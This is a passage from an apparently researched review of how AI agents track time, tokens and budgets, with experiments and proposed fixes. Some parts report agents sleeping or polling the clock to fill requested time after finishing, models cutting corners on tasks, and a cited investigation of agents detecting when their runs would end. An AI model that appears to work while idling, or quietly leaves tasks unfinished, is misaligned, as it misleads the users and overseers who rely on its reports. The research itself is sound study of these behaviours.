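An agent can run for the requested time without working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs, except those on science and general-knowledge questions. They counted an agent as still working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or a job it needed was running. Astra was still working in 11 of 49 runs. In 24 others it rechecked earlier work, which may have been useful, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol ran a sleep command in 3 of its 13 on-time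 runs. Fable had only four on-time runs and was still working in all of them.

Fable also filled time on one science question that it was asked to work on for 75 seconds. It had an answer after about 20 seconds, then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

This behaviour is hard to explain by impatience, since an agent that disliked delay would have handed in its finished work at once. It isn't evidence of concern for later results either, because sleeping doesn't improve them. The agent may have taken the instruction literally. Running time is therefore a poor measure of patience. Fable may lose nothing by stopping early, and Astra may do nothing for long stretches of its full-length runs.

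Agents that track time well also raise a safety concern. The researchers cite a public investigation into agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. But the researchers caution that neither stopping early nor sleeping is evidence that an agent is evading oversight.

### Forecasts that are too long

To test forecasting, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it. They compared the answer with how long the agent took in a separate run with no requested duration or time limit.

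| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 13 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |

Astra usually worked for close to the length of time the user requested, but its forecasts were typically off by a factor of almost three. An agent can meet a requested duration by checking a clock and adjusting as it works, but a clock doesn't help it predict how much work a task will need.

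A forecast can also be right on average by coincidence. In an earlier study, the researchers asked agents to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Both gave similar forecasts for most tasks, regardless of how long the tasks took, and Opus 4.8's usual forecast happened to be close to its average running time. On the full benchmark, the three newer agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the real running times. Sol's forecasts were consistently about three times the real times, so a user could correct them by dividing by three.

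*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* found larger overestimates on 68 short tasks, from writing a haiku to coding a text-search engine. Garikaparthi asked each model to forecast how many seconds its reply would take, then timed the reply. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times too high and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too high. Forecasts from two small open models tended to be too low and had no significant correlation with the real times.

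Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. On 11 pairs in which the harder-sounding task took less time, GPT-5 chose correctly only twice, so it was probably judging by difficulty. The evidence is weak, since in two of the pairs the real times differed by little more than a tenth of a second.

Feedback seemed to help. After GPT-5 learned how much it had overestimated one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. However, the tasks before and after the feedback were different, and GPT-5's estimates for individual tasks were still off by a factor of two to four.

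### Looking back on a finished run

Agents are better at estimating how long a finished run took, if they can see timestamps and other cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that removing these cues on 23 tasks raised the typical error fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. On the other tasks, the typical error without cues was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, so agents can still make a rough estimate from the work itself. The researchers also removed the models' hidden reasoning, which may account for some of the increase in error.

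With the cues in place, Fable's typical error was a factor of about 1.4. That seems too small to explain why, when asked to work for a long time, it often stopped after 30% of that time. It more likely stopped because it thought it had finished than because it thought the time was up, though the researchers did not ask it during those runs.

Without good cues, the errors can be much worse. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, GPT-4o spent about ten minutes on each of four agentic tasks and afterwards estimated that each had taken roughly half a minute or less.

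Agents also copy estimates from one another. *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier forum post about the AgentTime project, examines records from AI Village, where several agents work together on computers. After an agent saw another's estimate of elapsed time, its own next estimate was within 2 minutes of that estimate, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one incident, an agent claimed more than 80 minutes of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

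### Overestimating time but underestimating tokens

In the experiments of Bai and colleagues and in *BAGEN*, by contrast, models mostly underestimated how many tokens they would use. One might expect an agent that underestimates how much work it will do to underestimate how long it will run too.

One possible explanation is that models base their time forecasts on how long the work takes people. Training data probably contains many such durations but few records of how many tokens an agent used. Models do make some allowance for their own speed, but it may be too small. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long.

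The two kinds of forecast also cover different things. Resending the history raises the token counts in Bai and colleagues' study but probably adds much less to the running time, because providers can reuse processing they have already done. This can't be the full explanation, because models also underestimated how many tokens they would write.

A third possibility is that agents underestimate how fast they write, as *your agents are not time aware* reports. Suppose an agent that never waits for a tool expects to write 24,000 tokens at 20 per second, which would take 20 minutes. If it actually writes 48,000 tokens at 80 per second, it finishes in 10 minutes, half the time it expected, even though it wrote twice as many tokens.

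Models seem to leave reasoning out of their time forecasts. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, switching on reasoning made Qwen3-8B write three to five times as many tokens, and its median forecast fell from 0.78 to 0.59 of the real time. GPT-5's median overestimate shrank from 7.8 times the real time at the lowest reasoning effort to 3.8 times at the highest, as its replies took longer. An agent that reasons for long enough might therefore underestimate both time and tokens.

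None of these studies had the same agents forecast both clock time and tokens for the same tasks, so differences between the models, tasks and prompts may also contribute. Asking agents for both forecasts and their expected writing speed would show which explanation is right.

If one agent makes both errors, it could look impatient under a time limit and reckless under a token limit, even though it is patient. Suppose it expects a repair to take 20 minutes and 24,000 tokens. With 15 minutes left, it would submit a partial fix, although the repair would take only 10. With 30,000 tokens left and no deadline, it would start the repair and run out partway through.

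## Rushing because the context window seems nearly full

An agent may also stop early because it believes it is running out of room for text. The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. It rushed its work when it believed its context window was nearly full. Engineers call this behaviour *context anxiety*, though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anxious.

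### What Cognition saw

Cognition began offering Sonnet 4.5 in its coding agent, Devin, on September 29, 2025. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that the model improved Devin's planning by 18%, but that it worked in new ways that required the company to rethink Devin's design.

Nolan (2025) reports in the Fortune article *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Cognition's researchers found Sonnet 4.5 began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions as its context window filled. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of room, even when plenty remained. Its estimates of the tokens left were very precise but consistently too low, which is puzzling because the model automatically receives updates on how many remain.

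Cognition then switched on a test version of the model with a million-token context window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. The model stopped taking the shortcuts and worked normally again.

### Why the workaround is informative

Suppose an agent has used 150,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window. It has 50,000 left, but may believe it has only 20,000. If the workaround gives it a larger window but caps its use at 200,000 tokens, it still has 50,000 left but believes it has about 850,000.

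An agent with a fixed preference for finishing early would have stopped just as soon with the larger window, since the remaining work would have taken as many steps. The change therefore suggests that a belief about the limit contributed to the rushing. The model may still have been slightly impatient. If impatience and an expectation of being cut off had together caused the rushing, removing the expectation would have been enough to stop it.

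The workaround also provides some evidence against "context rot" as the explanation. Anthropic uses this term for a decline in a model's ability to recall information as its context grows, and reports it in all models to some degree. This could make an agent with 150,000 tokens of history careless, whatever it believes about its limit. But the agent would have had just as much history under the workaround, so its recall should have been just as poor. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the million-token version was still in testing and may have differed from the standard one in other ways.

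The workaround replaces one wrong belief about the remaining context with another. An agent that expects 850,000 more tokens has no reason to save its work before the 200,000-token cap, so the harness has to intervene at the right time.

An agent can also be wrong about what happens when the window is full. In many harnesses, compaction lets the run continue, but an agent that hasn't been told this might rush even if it knows exactly how many tokens it has left. In 2025 Anthropic advised developers to tell Claude about automatic compaction, since it might otherwise try to wrap up as it neared the limit. The suggested prompt also included an instruction never to stop a task early, so if the prompt worked, either the information or the instruction could be the reason.

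### Summaries and fresh starts

Anthropic had the same trouble with Sonnet 4.5 in its own harness for building software over several hours. It compared compaction, where the same agent continues from a summary, with a context reset, where the harness clears the window and starts a new agent with a written handover.

A handover might consist of a progress file and a list of tests. In an example from Anthropic, the test list has 150 of 200 tests passing, and the progress file includes which failing test to investigate next. The new agent reads these files and the history of code changes, then continues. Anything missing from them is lost unless the agent can work it out from the code. Resets also made the harness more complicated and each run slower and more expensive.

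Compaction alone wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so resets became essential. According to Anthropic, compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate, so the anxiety can persist. This is a little surprising, because compaction also frees up tokens, and an agent that considered only how many were left should have stopped rushing. Perhaps the summaries preserved the agent's remarks about running short, or the agent judged by how long the session had lasted.

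Resets are weaker evidence about the cause than Cognition's workaround because they change how much room the agent believes it has left and also remove old text that may have been harming its recall. Anthropic recommended resets for both problems.

With Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. One of its posts reports that the new model had largely lost the behaviour, while a later post, *Scaling Managed Agents*, reports that it was gone and calls the resets "dead weight". Opus 4.5 is not among the models that automatically receive updates on how much context remains, so it may have rushed less partly because it had no count to react to.

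This evidence comes from what engineers saw while building products. Neither company published how often the model rushed, and neither randomly assigned runs to different context windows. The reports agree, and the workaround is a clever test, but nobody outside Cognition can tell how large its effect was.

### Giving up on long answers

The first systematic study, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so its length roughly doubles with each added disk, from 3 moves with two disks to 4,095 with twelve. A panel of language models then checked each model's reasoning for remarks that the full solution would be too long to write out.

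The researchers separated failures where the model gave up, citing a lack of room, from those where it tried and got the answer wrong. Giving up accounted for 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek R1, but only 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.5 was among the least affected, even though the term became famous because of it. However, the puzzle requires one long answer, whereas Cognition observed an agent whose history grew over many steps.

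Some of the worry was probably justified. By the study's estimate, a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move, so a twelve-disk answer would take about 102,000 tokens, more than the 64,000-token output limit. A ten-disk answer would take about 26,000 tokens and would fit.

Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour to wrong estimates of length. Models that voiced the worry overestimated the tokens in their answers by 24%, and those that didn't underestimated them by 19%. However, the researchers got these estimates by showing each model its finished answer and asking it to count the tokens. This measures how well a model counts tokens in existing text, which may differ from how well it forecast the length when it decided whether to try.

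Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when a model's output expressed the worry, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. This doesn't establish that the worry caused the failures, since a model that is already failing at a puzzle may be more likely to write that the answer is too long. Detection was also rough. On 50 samples that humans also read, the panel flagged the worry in 21% of the cases where the human readers found none and missed it in 20% of the cases where they found it.

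A training experiment gives a better idea of how much the worry mattered. The researchers trained a small open model on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such remarks. On seven-disk puzzles, which it had not trained on, the rate of detected worry fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from one puzzle in 30 to two (3.3% to 6.7%). The model would therefore have failed most of the time even without the worry. On small grids where it had to find the shortest path, accuracy rose from 3% to 30%, but training on all correct solutions, including those with such remarks, raised it nearly as much, to 23%.

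### Stating a limit that nobody enforces

A cleaner test is to tell an agent it has a token limit but not enforce the limit. If believing in a limit makes the agent rush, it should do worse or stop sooner than an agent that wasn't told about one.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) included this condition in a randomized experiment with 136 short Python programs, each with a bug. The agent ran on a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. At each step it submitted a complete corrected program and learned how many hidden tests it had passed. The limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Each condition had 544 runs.

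| What the prompt added | Limit enforced? | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| The limit | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Nothing | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| An unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| The limit | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Stating a limit without enforcing it did not make the agent rush. The agent repaired slightly more programs than it did with no stated limit, and 121 of its roughly 128 unsuccessful runs continued until they hit a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, about 26 times the limit in the prompt. The small improvement may have nothing to do with budgets, because an unrelated sentence raised the success rate by seven points when the limit was enforced.

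Stating the limit didn't help when it was real, either. The agent did 2.8 points worse than with the unrelated sentence, which could be chance. With a tighter limit of 1,000 tokens, it did 4.2 points worse, which is less likely to be chance. If the stated limit made the agent hurry, we would expect a small loss, but an effect this small could have other explanations.

The agent had little opportunity to cut corners in this experiment. It had no checks to skip or report to leave out, and it couldn't call a wrong program finished, because the harness ran the tests. It may also have ignored the sentence about the budget. In Cognition's work, Sonnet 4.5 had a running count and long tasks it could declare complete, so the two results don't contradict each other.

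*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on longer tasks. The agents had to label millions of items, for example by judging whether a person or a language model had written each document. Each run had a budget of 10 hours and 5 million tokens. That was far too few tokens to query the model about every item, so the agent had to build a labeling method that used fewer tokens, such as a small trained model. The agent could check its remaining budget at any time.

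Of 60 runs, 21 ran out of tokens, and 8 of those had not delivered the required file. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch its token budget, then started a script that queried the model thousands of times and soon ran out. These agents used too many tokens, the opposite of what Sonnet 4.5 did.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the budget still stated but no longer enforced. Some results improved a great deal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 5's average score at spotting machine-written documents rose from 0.71 to 0.93, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.50 to 0.80. Because they repeated only runs that had hit the limit, some of the gain may come from the second try, and the comparison can't show whether the stated budget made any of the other agents stop too soon.

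The other 39 runs ended when the agent declared the task complete. In one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file with millions of items, saw the first 49 and a notice that the display was cut off, and concluded that there were only 49. It labelled those and finished with about 4.95 million tokens unused. The agent had misjudged the size of the task, not its budget, although from the outside its behavior looks like extreme haste.

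### How models behave in 2026

Some newer models still finish early when told that their context window is filling up. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for replacing parts of their own history with summaries. The harness warned the models when the window was nearly full. With a window of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its final answer after the warning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually made room and continued.

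The warning was accurate, so Opus 5.5 wasn't mistaken about how much context remained. It could free up more space but seldom did. On questions about US government finances, it scored lower with small context windows than when the harness compacted the history automatically, so it probably answered some questions too early.

Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" more broadly, for compacting much earlier than necessary. In the main experiment, the prompt told models not to consider compacting until the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically first compacted a 128,000-token window when it was 29% full, and Opus 5.5 when it was 16% full. With windows of that size or larger and no such instruction, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than they did with automatic compaction, while GPT and Opus lost little or nothing.

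An agent that compacts its context early keeps working rather than giving up, and compacting early can be efficient. In *CTXAgent* (2026), Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol managed their own context and cut the cost of a session by 16% to 58%. Their scores fell by a few percent on a mixed set of sessions and rose on a harder set. Kimi K3's developers penalized overly long runs during training, which may have taught the model to save tokens even when it has room. Such a habit would persist even if the model knew exactly how much room it had.

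Early stopping also persists. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists finishing long tasks among the points that need attention with Claude Fable 5.1, and early stopping in long agent prompts among those for Claude Haiku 5.5. Neither entry gives the context window as a cause. A developer could easily test whether it is one with Cognition's workaround, by giving the same agent a larger window, capping its use at the old limit and counting how many tasks it finishes.

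## Enforcing budgets and training agents to respect them

In the job negotiation, agents with an exact countdown on every turn still failed to close about two thirds of their deals. When a correct figure isn't enough, a developer can make the harness block actions that would exceed the agent's budget, use a separate program to plan ahead for the agent, put estimates of what more work would achieve in the prompt, or train the agent with rewards for keeping to a limit.

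### Planning outside the agent

In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to pay for each tool call. They took 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, offered the agent about 20 relevant tools for each task, and gave each tool a random price of 5 to 50 units per call. The budget was 50 units, enough for one call at the highest price or ten at the lowest. An agent that went over budget got no credit for its answer.

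Agents built on GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of tasks even when they received exact prices and a running total, so losing count can't explain the overspending. They overspent largely because they kept retrying failed calls and exploring without making progress. The researchers call choices "myopic" when they look reasonable one at a time but leave too little money for the rest of the task, which is closer to shallow planning than to impatience.

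Their remedy, INTENT, checks each tool call before the agent makes it. A separate language model, trained on logs of past tool calls, simulates the rest of the run on the assumption that every call gives the agent what it wanted. This shows which calls the agent is likely to make. Another trained model estimates the chance *p* that each call will really succeed. If the agent retries until a call succeeds, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a call with price *c* has an expected cost of

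*c* / *p*.

INTENT adds up these costs and blocks the call if the total exceeds the remaining budget. The agent then receives the list of simulated calls with their estimated chances of success and can revise its plan.

Suppose an agent with 50 units left plans a web search that costs 10 and works half the time, then a query to a data service that costs 20 and works 80% of the time. The expected cost is 20 + 25, or 45 units, so INTENT allows the search. If the search worked only a third of the time, the expected cost would be 55 and INTENT would block it. An operator can make the check stricter or looser by multiplying the expected cost by a factor.

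INTENT therefore changes how the run is planned and gives the agent a forecast of its own spending, but does not change the model or its training. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | Blocks overspending? | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | No | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Prices and running total shown | No | 30.9 | 48.5 |
| Fixed quota of calls for each tool | Yes | 46.4 | 57.7 |
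| BATS | Yes | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| One random simulation of the rest of the run | Yes | 58.9 | 71.4 |
| INTENT | Yes | 63.8 | 76.0 |

With either model, INTENT also scored at least 10 points higher than the methods that block overspending without simulating the rest of the run, so blocking accounts for only part of the improvement. The single random simulation did worse than INTENT, probably because one lucky simulated run can make an expensive plan look cheap.

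With prices and a running total, GPT-5 nano overspent on only 12.4% of tasks. Even if it had solved all of those within budget, its success rate would have been about 61%, well below INTENT's. The researchers suggest that reasoning models keep to a budget by being too cautious. But GPT-5 nano spent 38 units per task on average, compared with 29 under INTENT, so wasted calls may also have contributed to its failures. INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the basic agent with GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano.

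### Estimates of what more work would achieve

An agent that knows how much of its budget a search or test uses still has to judge whether another one is worthwhile. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) puts estimates of the relevant probabilities in the prompt. In its basic form, the method changes only what the agent knows, by adding information about the task rather than the budget.

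Their simplest test has three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one first. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a stated discount factor. In one game, the boxes had a 4%, 68% and 28% chance of holding the prize, and the factor was 0.2. Guessing the second box at once earns 0.68 on average, while checking first earns at most 0.2. Because the task sets the discount factor, an agent that guesses immediately is responding correctly to the stated discount, and its choice isn't evidence about its own patience.

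The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 such games. Without the probabilities, it earned 0.476 on average and followed the researchers' reference strategy in 23% of games. With the probabilities, it earned 0.625 and followed the strategy in 94%. The reference strategy earned 0.649.

The rewards are a better guide than the match rate, because the strategy the researchers describe isn't always the best one. An agent following it guesses only if one box's probability is above the discount factor, and otherwise checks the most likely box. With chances of 45%, 30% and 25% and a discount factor of 0.5, the agent would check first and earn 0.375 on average, although guessing immediately would earn 0.45.

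The probabilities helped only when the model could reason before acting. With reasoning switched off, the model earned 0.436 with the probabilities and 0.441 without them. In the game with the 68% box, it checked the first box, then the second, and then guessed the third, when the prize was down to 0.04.

The gains were much smaller in more realistic tasks. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or take a penalty to look up a document first. Its stated confidence was off by an average of 62 percentage points, so the researchers corrected it using the model's past accuracy, which reduced the error to 3 points. With the corrected estimates, the model's average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293.

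In another task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code to see whether it worked, but each action reduced the final reward. File names contained clues, which a small predictor turned into probabilities. Using these probabilities raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240 without training the agent.

Reinforcement learning without the estimates raised the reward further, to 0.259. But the agent always tested before running its code, even when running the code cost little, as it had without training or estimates. Training with the estimates raised the reward to 0.268, and the agent varied its approach with the costs. The increase in reward was statistically significant only when running the code cost no more than a test. When the researchers substituted confident but wrong estimates, the reward fell to 0.203,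 lower than with no estimates.

### Rewarding a model for using its time

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, changed what a model is rewarded for. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate examples from larger models, including a million solutions that a model with a timer had produced under various time limits. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on the clock:

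- A late answer earned nothing.
- A wrong answer on time earned a small fixed reward.
- A correct answer on time earned the fixed reward, a reward for accuracy and a bonus for using the time available.

If the model took *t* seconds of a limit of *T*, the bonus was proportional to

sin(π/2 × *t*/*T*).

A correct answer was worth more the later it came, as long as it met the deadline. Using half the time earned 71% of the maximum bonus and using 90% earned 99%, so the bonus grew very little near the end. The researchers also scaled the model's measured writing time during training to simulate faster and slower machines.

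The hardest test gave the model 75% of the time taken by a run without a limit. The model could check a timer at any point. The table gives the percentage of answers that arrived on time for contest mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and somewhat easier mathematics (MATH).

| Training | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
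| Imitation, then reinforcement learning without time limits | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the time reward | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Imitation produced most of the gain. The time reward added nothing on MATH, and its extra gain on AIME would be two problems if the test used the usual 30. However, reinforcement learning without time limits undid much of the gain from imitation on both MATH and AIME, so the time reward may matter mainly because it preserves that gain. The fully trained model also answered more questions correctly within the time limit, with the share rising from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME and from 20% to 36% on GPQA-Diamond.

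The models often missed deadlines even when they checked the time. Before training, Qwen3-8B checked the timer at least once on 94% of the science questions but finished only 36% on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked it on every AIME problem and finished a third of them on time. Some of these checks may have come too late to help, but the models also seem to have had trouble shortening their reasoning. After training, Qwen3-8B reasoned at greater length when it had more time, whereas before training the length had hardly changed.

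The trained model also scored much higher on text adventure games with time limits, going from 2.3 to 27.5 points on *Zork I*. But all four test games were among the 16 it had trained on, so it may have learned the games as well as how to manage its time.

### From token limits to task budgets

Earlier work controlled the length of a model's reasoning in tokens. Ma and colleagues point out that this amounts to controlling time as long as the model calls no tools. In 2025, a method called s1 controlled length from outside the model, either by ending its reasoning early or by adding the word "Wait" to prolong it. L1 trained a model by reinforcement learning to match a length stated in the prompt, while token-budget-aware reasoning estimated a suitable length for each question and put that in the prompt. Google offered developers a similar setting for Gemini 2.5, but its Japanese documentation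 page *Gemini の思考* warns that the model might go over or under the budget. Once models began to call tools, which can take seconds or hours, researchers and providers also started to set limits for whole runs.

Current provider features differ in what they tell the model and what they enforce.

| Feature | What the model reads | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's context counter | The size of the window, then tokens used and left after each tool call | Output stops when the window is full |
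| Anthropic's task budgets | A running countdown | Nothing, because the budget is advisory |
| Anthropic's session spending cap | No countdown in the documented example | The session pauses after the current query |
| Codex's shared token budget | Periodic reminders | The run stops after the current response |
| Codex's goal budget | An instruction to wrap up once the budget is gone | The agent should finish with a summary |

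The features change quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic listed four models that received the context counter. By late November, it had dropped two of them, Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, from the list. Anyone who compares agents' behaviour over time therefore needs to record which counters each agent received.

The smallest task budget developers can set is 20,000 tokens. Anthropic recommends starting with a budget that would cover about 99% of normal runs. Developers can't use task budgets in Managed Agents, the service whose enforced spending cap paused Avilla's market-research agent.

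In June 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude may refuse a task, reduce its scope or stop early if the budget is clearly too small. An agent that does this may look lazy or impatient, although it has read its remaining budget correctly and is avoiding work it can't finish. Anthropic advises raising the budget before investigating other causes.

A mistake in the harness can also give the agent a wrong count of its remaining tokens. In Anthropic's code-audit example, the countdown should show 81,000 tokens after the agent has used 19,000. If the harness resends the full history and also subtracts the 19,000 tokens itself, Anthropic's server subtracts them again and the countdown shows about 62,000. The agent follows this countdown and wraps up too soon. The countdown can also be too high. If the harness replaces the history with a summary and doesn't report what the agent has already used, the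 countdown restarts from nearly the full budget.

Codex reminds agents of their shared token budget and also enforces it. The budget covers all the agents working on one run, and rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, a change to the Codex code, sets reminders at every 10% of the limit by default. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, explains that an agent can finish its current response after the budget runs out, but the harness then ends the run. In the example settings, a token the model reads counts a tenth as much as one it writes, so an agent would need to know these weights to check the balance by counting tokens.

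According to Vaughan's *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026), when the goal budget runs out, the harness tells the agent to start no substantial new work, summarize its progress and list the remaining obstacles and next steps. This handover could prevent an agent from reaching its limit with nothing to show, even if it never tracked its usage.

### What a repair can show about the cause

If correct information about the budget is enough to fix an agent's behaviour, a tracking failure is the more likely explanation, because the model and its rewards haven't changed. In the box game, by contrast, the agent improved because it learned odds it couldn't have known before, so the improvement isn't evidence that it had lost count of anything. Advice can also make the cause harder to identify. The Budget Tracker gave agents a spending guideline as well as a count, and either could have helped.

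INTENT's agents already had an exact balance, and they did better when a separate program worked out what their plans would cost. Shallow planning or poor forecasts would explain this better than a lost count or a preference for early rewards. But INTENT also blocks calls and sends the agents feedback, so its results don't show whether the agents could have used the forecast without being stopped.

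Correcting short-sighted behavior through training does not reveal what caused it. Suppose one agent submits a partial fix for 10 points because it wrongly believes that three steps remain, and another does so because it is impatient. If training consistently rewards the four-step rebuild, both will learn to choose it. The first may have learned to count and the second may have become more patient, but either could have just acquired a habit of rebuilding. Training can raise an agent's reward and still leave it with a fixed habit. In the file-reading task, the agent without estimates always tested first, however large the penalty for testing, both before and after reinforcement learning.

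Timely Machine's model reasoned for longer when it had more time, which a fixed habit can't explain. Training must have strengthened the link between the time limit and the model's behaviour. But the model would have changed in the same way if it had already understood the limit and had only learned that respecting it is rewarded.

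## Experiments that separate lost count from impatience

Return to the agent that has six steps left and can bank 10 points now or earn 16 by completing a four-step rebuild. Four different agents might all bank:

- Agent A is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.8. It values the rebuild at 0.8⁴ × 16, or about 6.6 points.
- Agent B is patient but believes that only three steps remain, so it expects the rebuild to earn nothing.
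- Agent C is patient but expects a 20% chance at each step that the harness will end the run. It gives itself a 41% chance of finishing, so it also values the rebuild at about 6.6 points.
- Agent D looks only one step ahead. It compares 10 points for banking with nothing for the first step of the rebuild.

One choice can't tell these agents apart, but an experimenter can change the choice and offer it again in a fresh run.

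Suppose the rebuild takes two steps instead of four. A and C now value it at 0.8² × 16, or 10.24 points, which is just enough to make them wait. B waits too, because two steps fit into the three it believes it has. D still sees no reward within one step, so it banks.

If the rebuild again takes four steps but earns 30 points, A and C value it at about 12.3 points and wait. B still expects to run out of steps, so the larger reward doesn't change its choice. D still doesn't look far enough ahead to see the reward.

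Finally, suppose the agents face the original rewards, but a countdown shows six steps left and the harness guarantees all six. If the agents act on this information, B can see that it has enough steps and C no longer has to allow for a cut-off, so both wait. The choices of A and D don't change.

| Agent | Rebuild takes two steps | Rebuild earns 30 points | Trusted countdown and guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
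| A: discounts at 0.8 per step | Waits | Waits | Banks |
| B: believes three steps remain | Waits | Banks | Waits |
| C: expects a 20% risk per step | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| D: looks one step ahead | Banks | Banks | Banks |

Each agent has its own pattern. Only the countdown separates A from C, because a constant risk of cut-off affects choices exactly as a discount factor does. Some researchers would say that C discounts too. *Why wait?* (2026), which seeks a common account of waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, says the most important origin of discounting is the risk of never collecting a later reward. The distinction still matters because a guarantee against cut-off removes C's reason for banking but not A's.

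### Where the patterns overlap

These patterns depend on the numbers chosen. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 banks in all three versions, as D does, but a larger reward would distinguish them. If the rebuild earned 50 points, the impatient agent would value it at 12 and wait, while D would still bank. The same reward would distinguish an agent that expects a 30% risk per step from one that believes only one step remains. Both bank in the first two versions and wait when there is a countdown, but only the agent that expects the risk would wait for 50 points without a countdown.

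An agent can also have both problems at once. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.87 and also believes that three steps remain. It waits for the two-step rebuild, which it values at 12.1 points. It banks when the four-step rebuild earns 30 points, because it expects to run out of steps first. It also banks when it sees the countdown, because it values 16 points after four steps at only 9.2. None of the four agents has this pattern. If the experimenter adds the countdown and raises the reward to 30 points at the same time, the agent values the rebuild at 17.2 points and waits.

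Other mixtures are harder to detect. An agent with a discount factor of 0.94 that also expects a 6% risk per step waits in all three versions, so it makes the same choices as C even though it is slightly impatient. An experimenter therefore needs to test several reward sizes and delays, and to make the changes together as well as one at a time.

### Six controls for real models

With a real model, the experimenter doesn't know what the agent believes or how far ahead it plans, and each change may have side effects. Six further controls help, and the table shows how the four agents would respond to each. Unless stated otherwise, the controls use the original rewards and no countdown.

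| Control | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how likely it is that at least four steps remain | Near 100% | Near 0% | About 41% | Near 100% |
| Mention the limit without a number | Banks | Banks | Banks | Banks |
| Display twelve steps but enforce six | Banks | Waits | Banks | Banks |
| Offer 10 points now or a guaranteed 16 four steps later, as a single choice | Takes 10 | Takes 16 | Takes 16 | Takes 16 |
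| Assign the rebuild, with ample steps and no option to bank | Completes it | Completes it | Completes it | Completes it |
| Tell the agent to maximize its total by the end of the run | Waits | Banks | Banks | Banks |

The assigned rebuild tests competence and should come first. If an agent can't complete the rebuild under easy conditions, banking is a sensible choice and isn't evidence of how patient it is or how well it counts. The limit on messages served this purpose in the job negotiation. Sehgal and colleagues restricted their later tests to three models, partly because others had closed too few deals for an informative comparison.

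Experimenters should ask the agent about remaining steps in terms of probability, because a single best guess may not show that the agent thinks it could be cut off. If an agent gives a probability well above the 62.5% threshold and still banks, a lost count is an unlikely explanation, but impatience and shallow planning remain possible.

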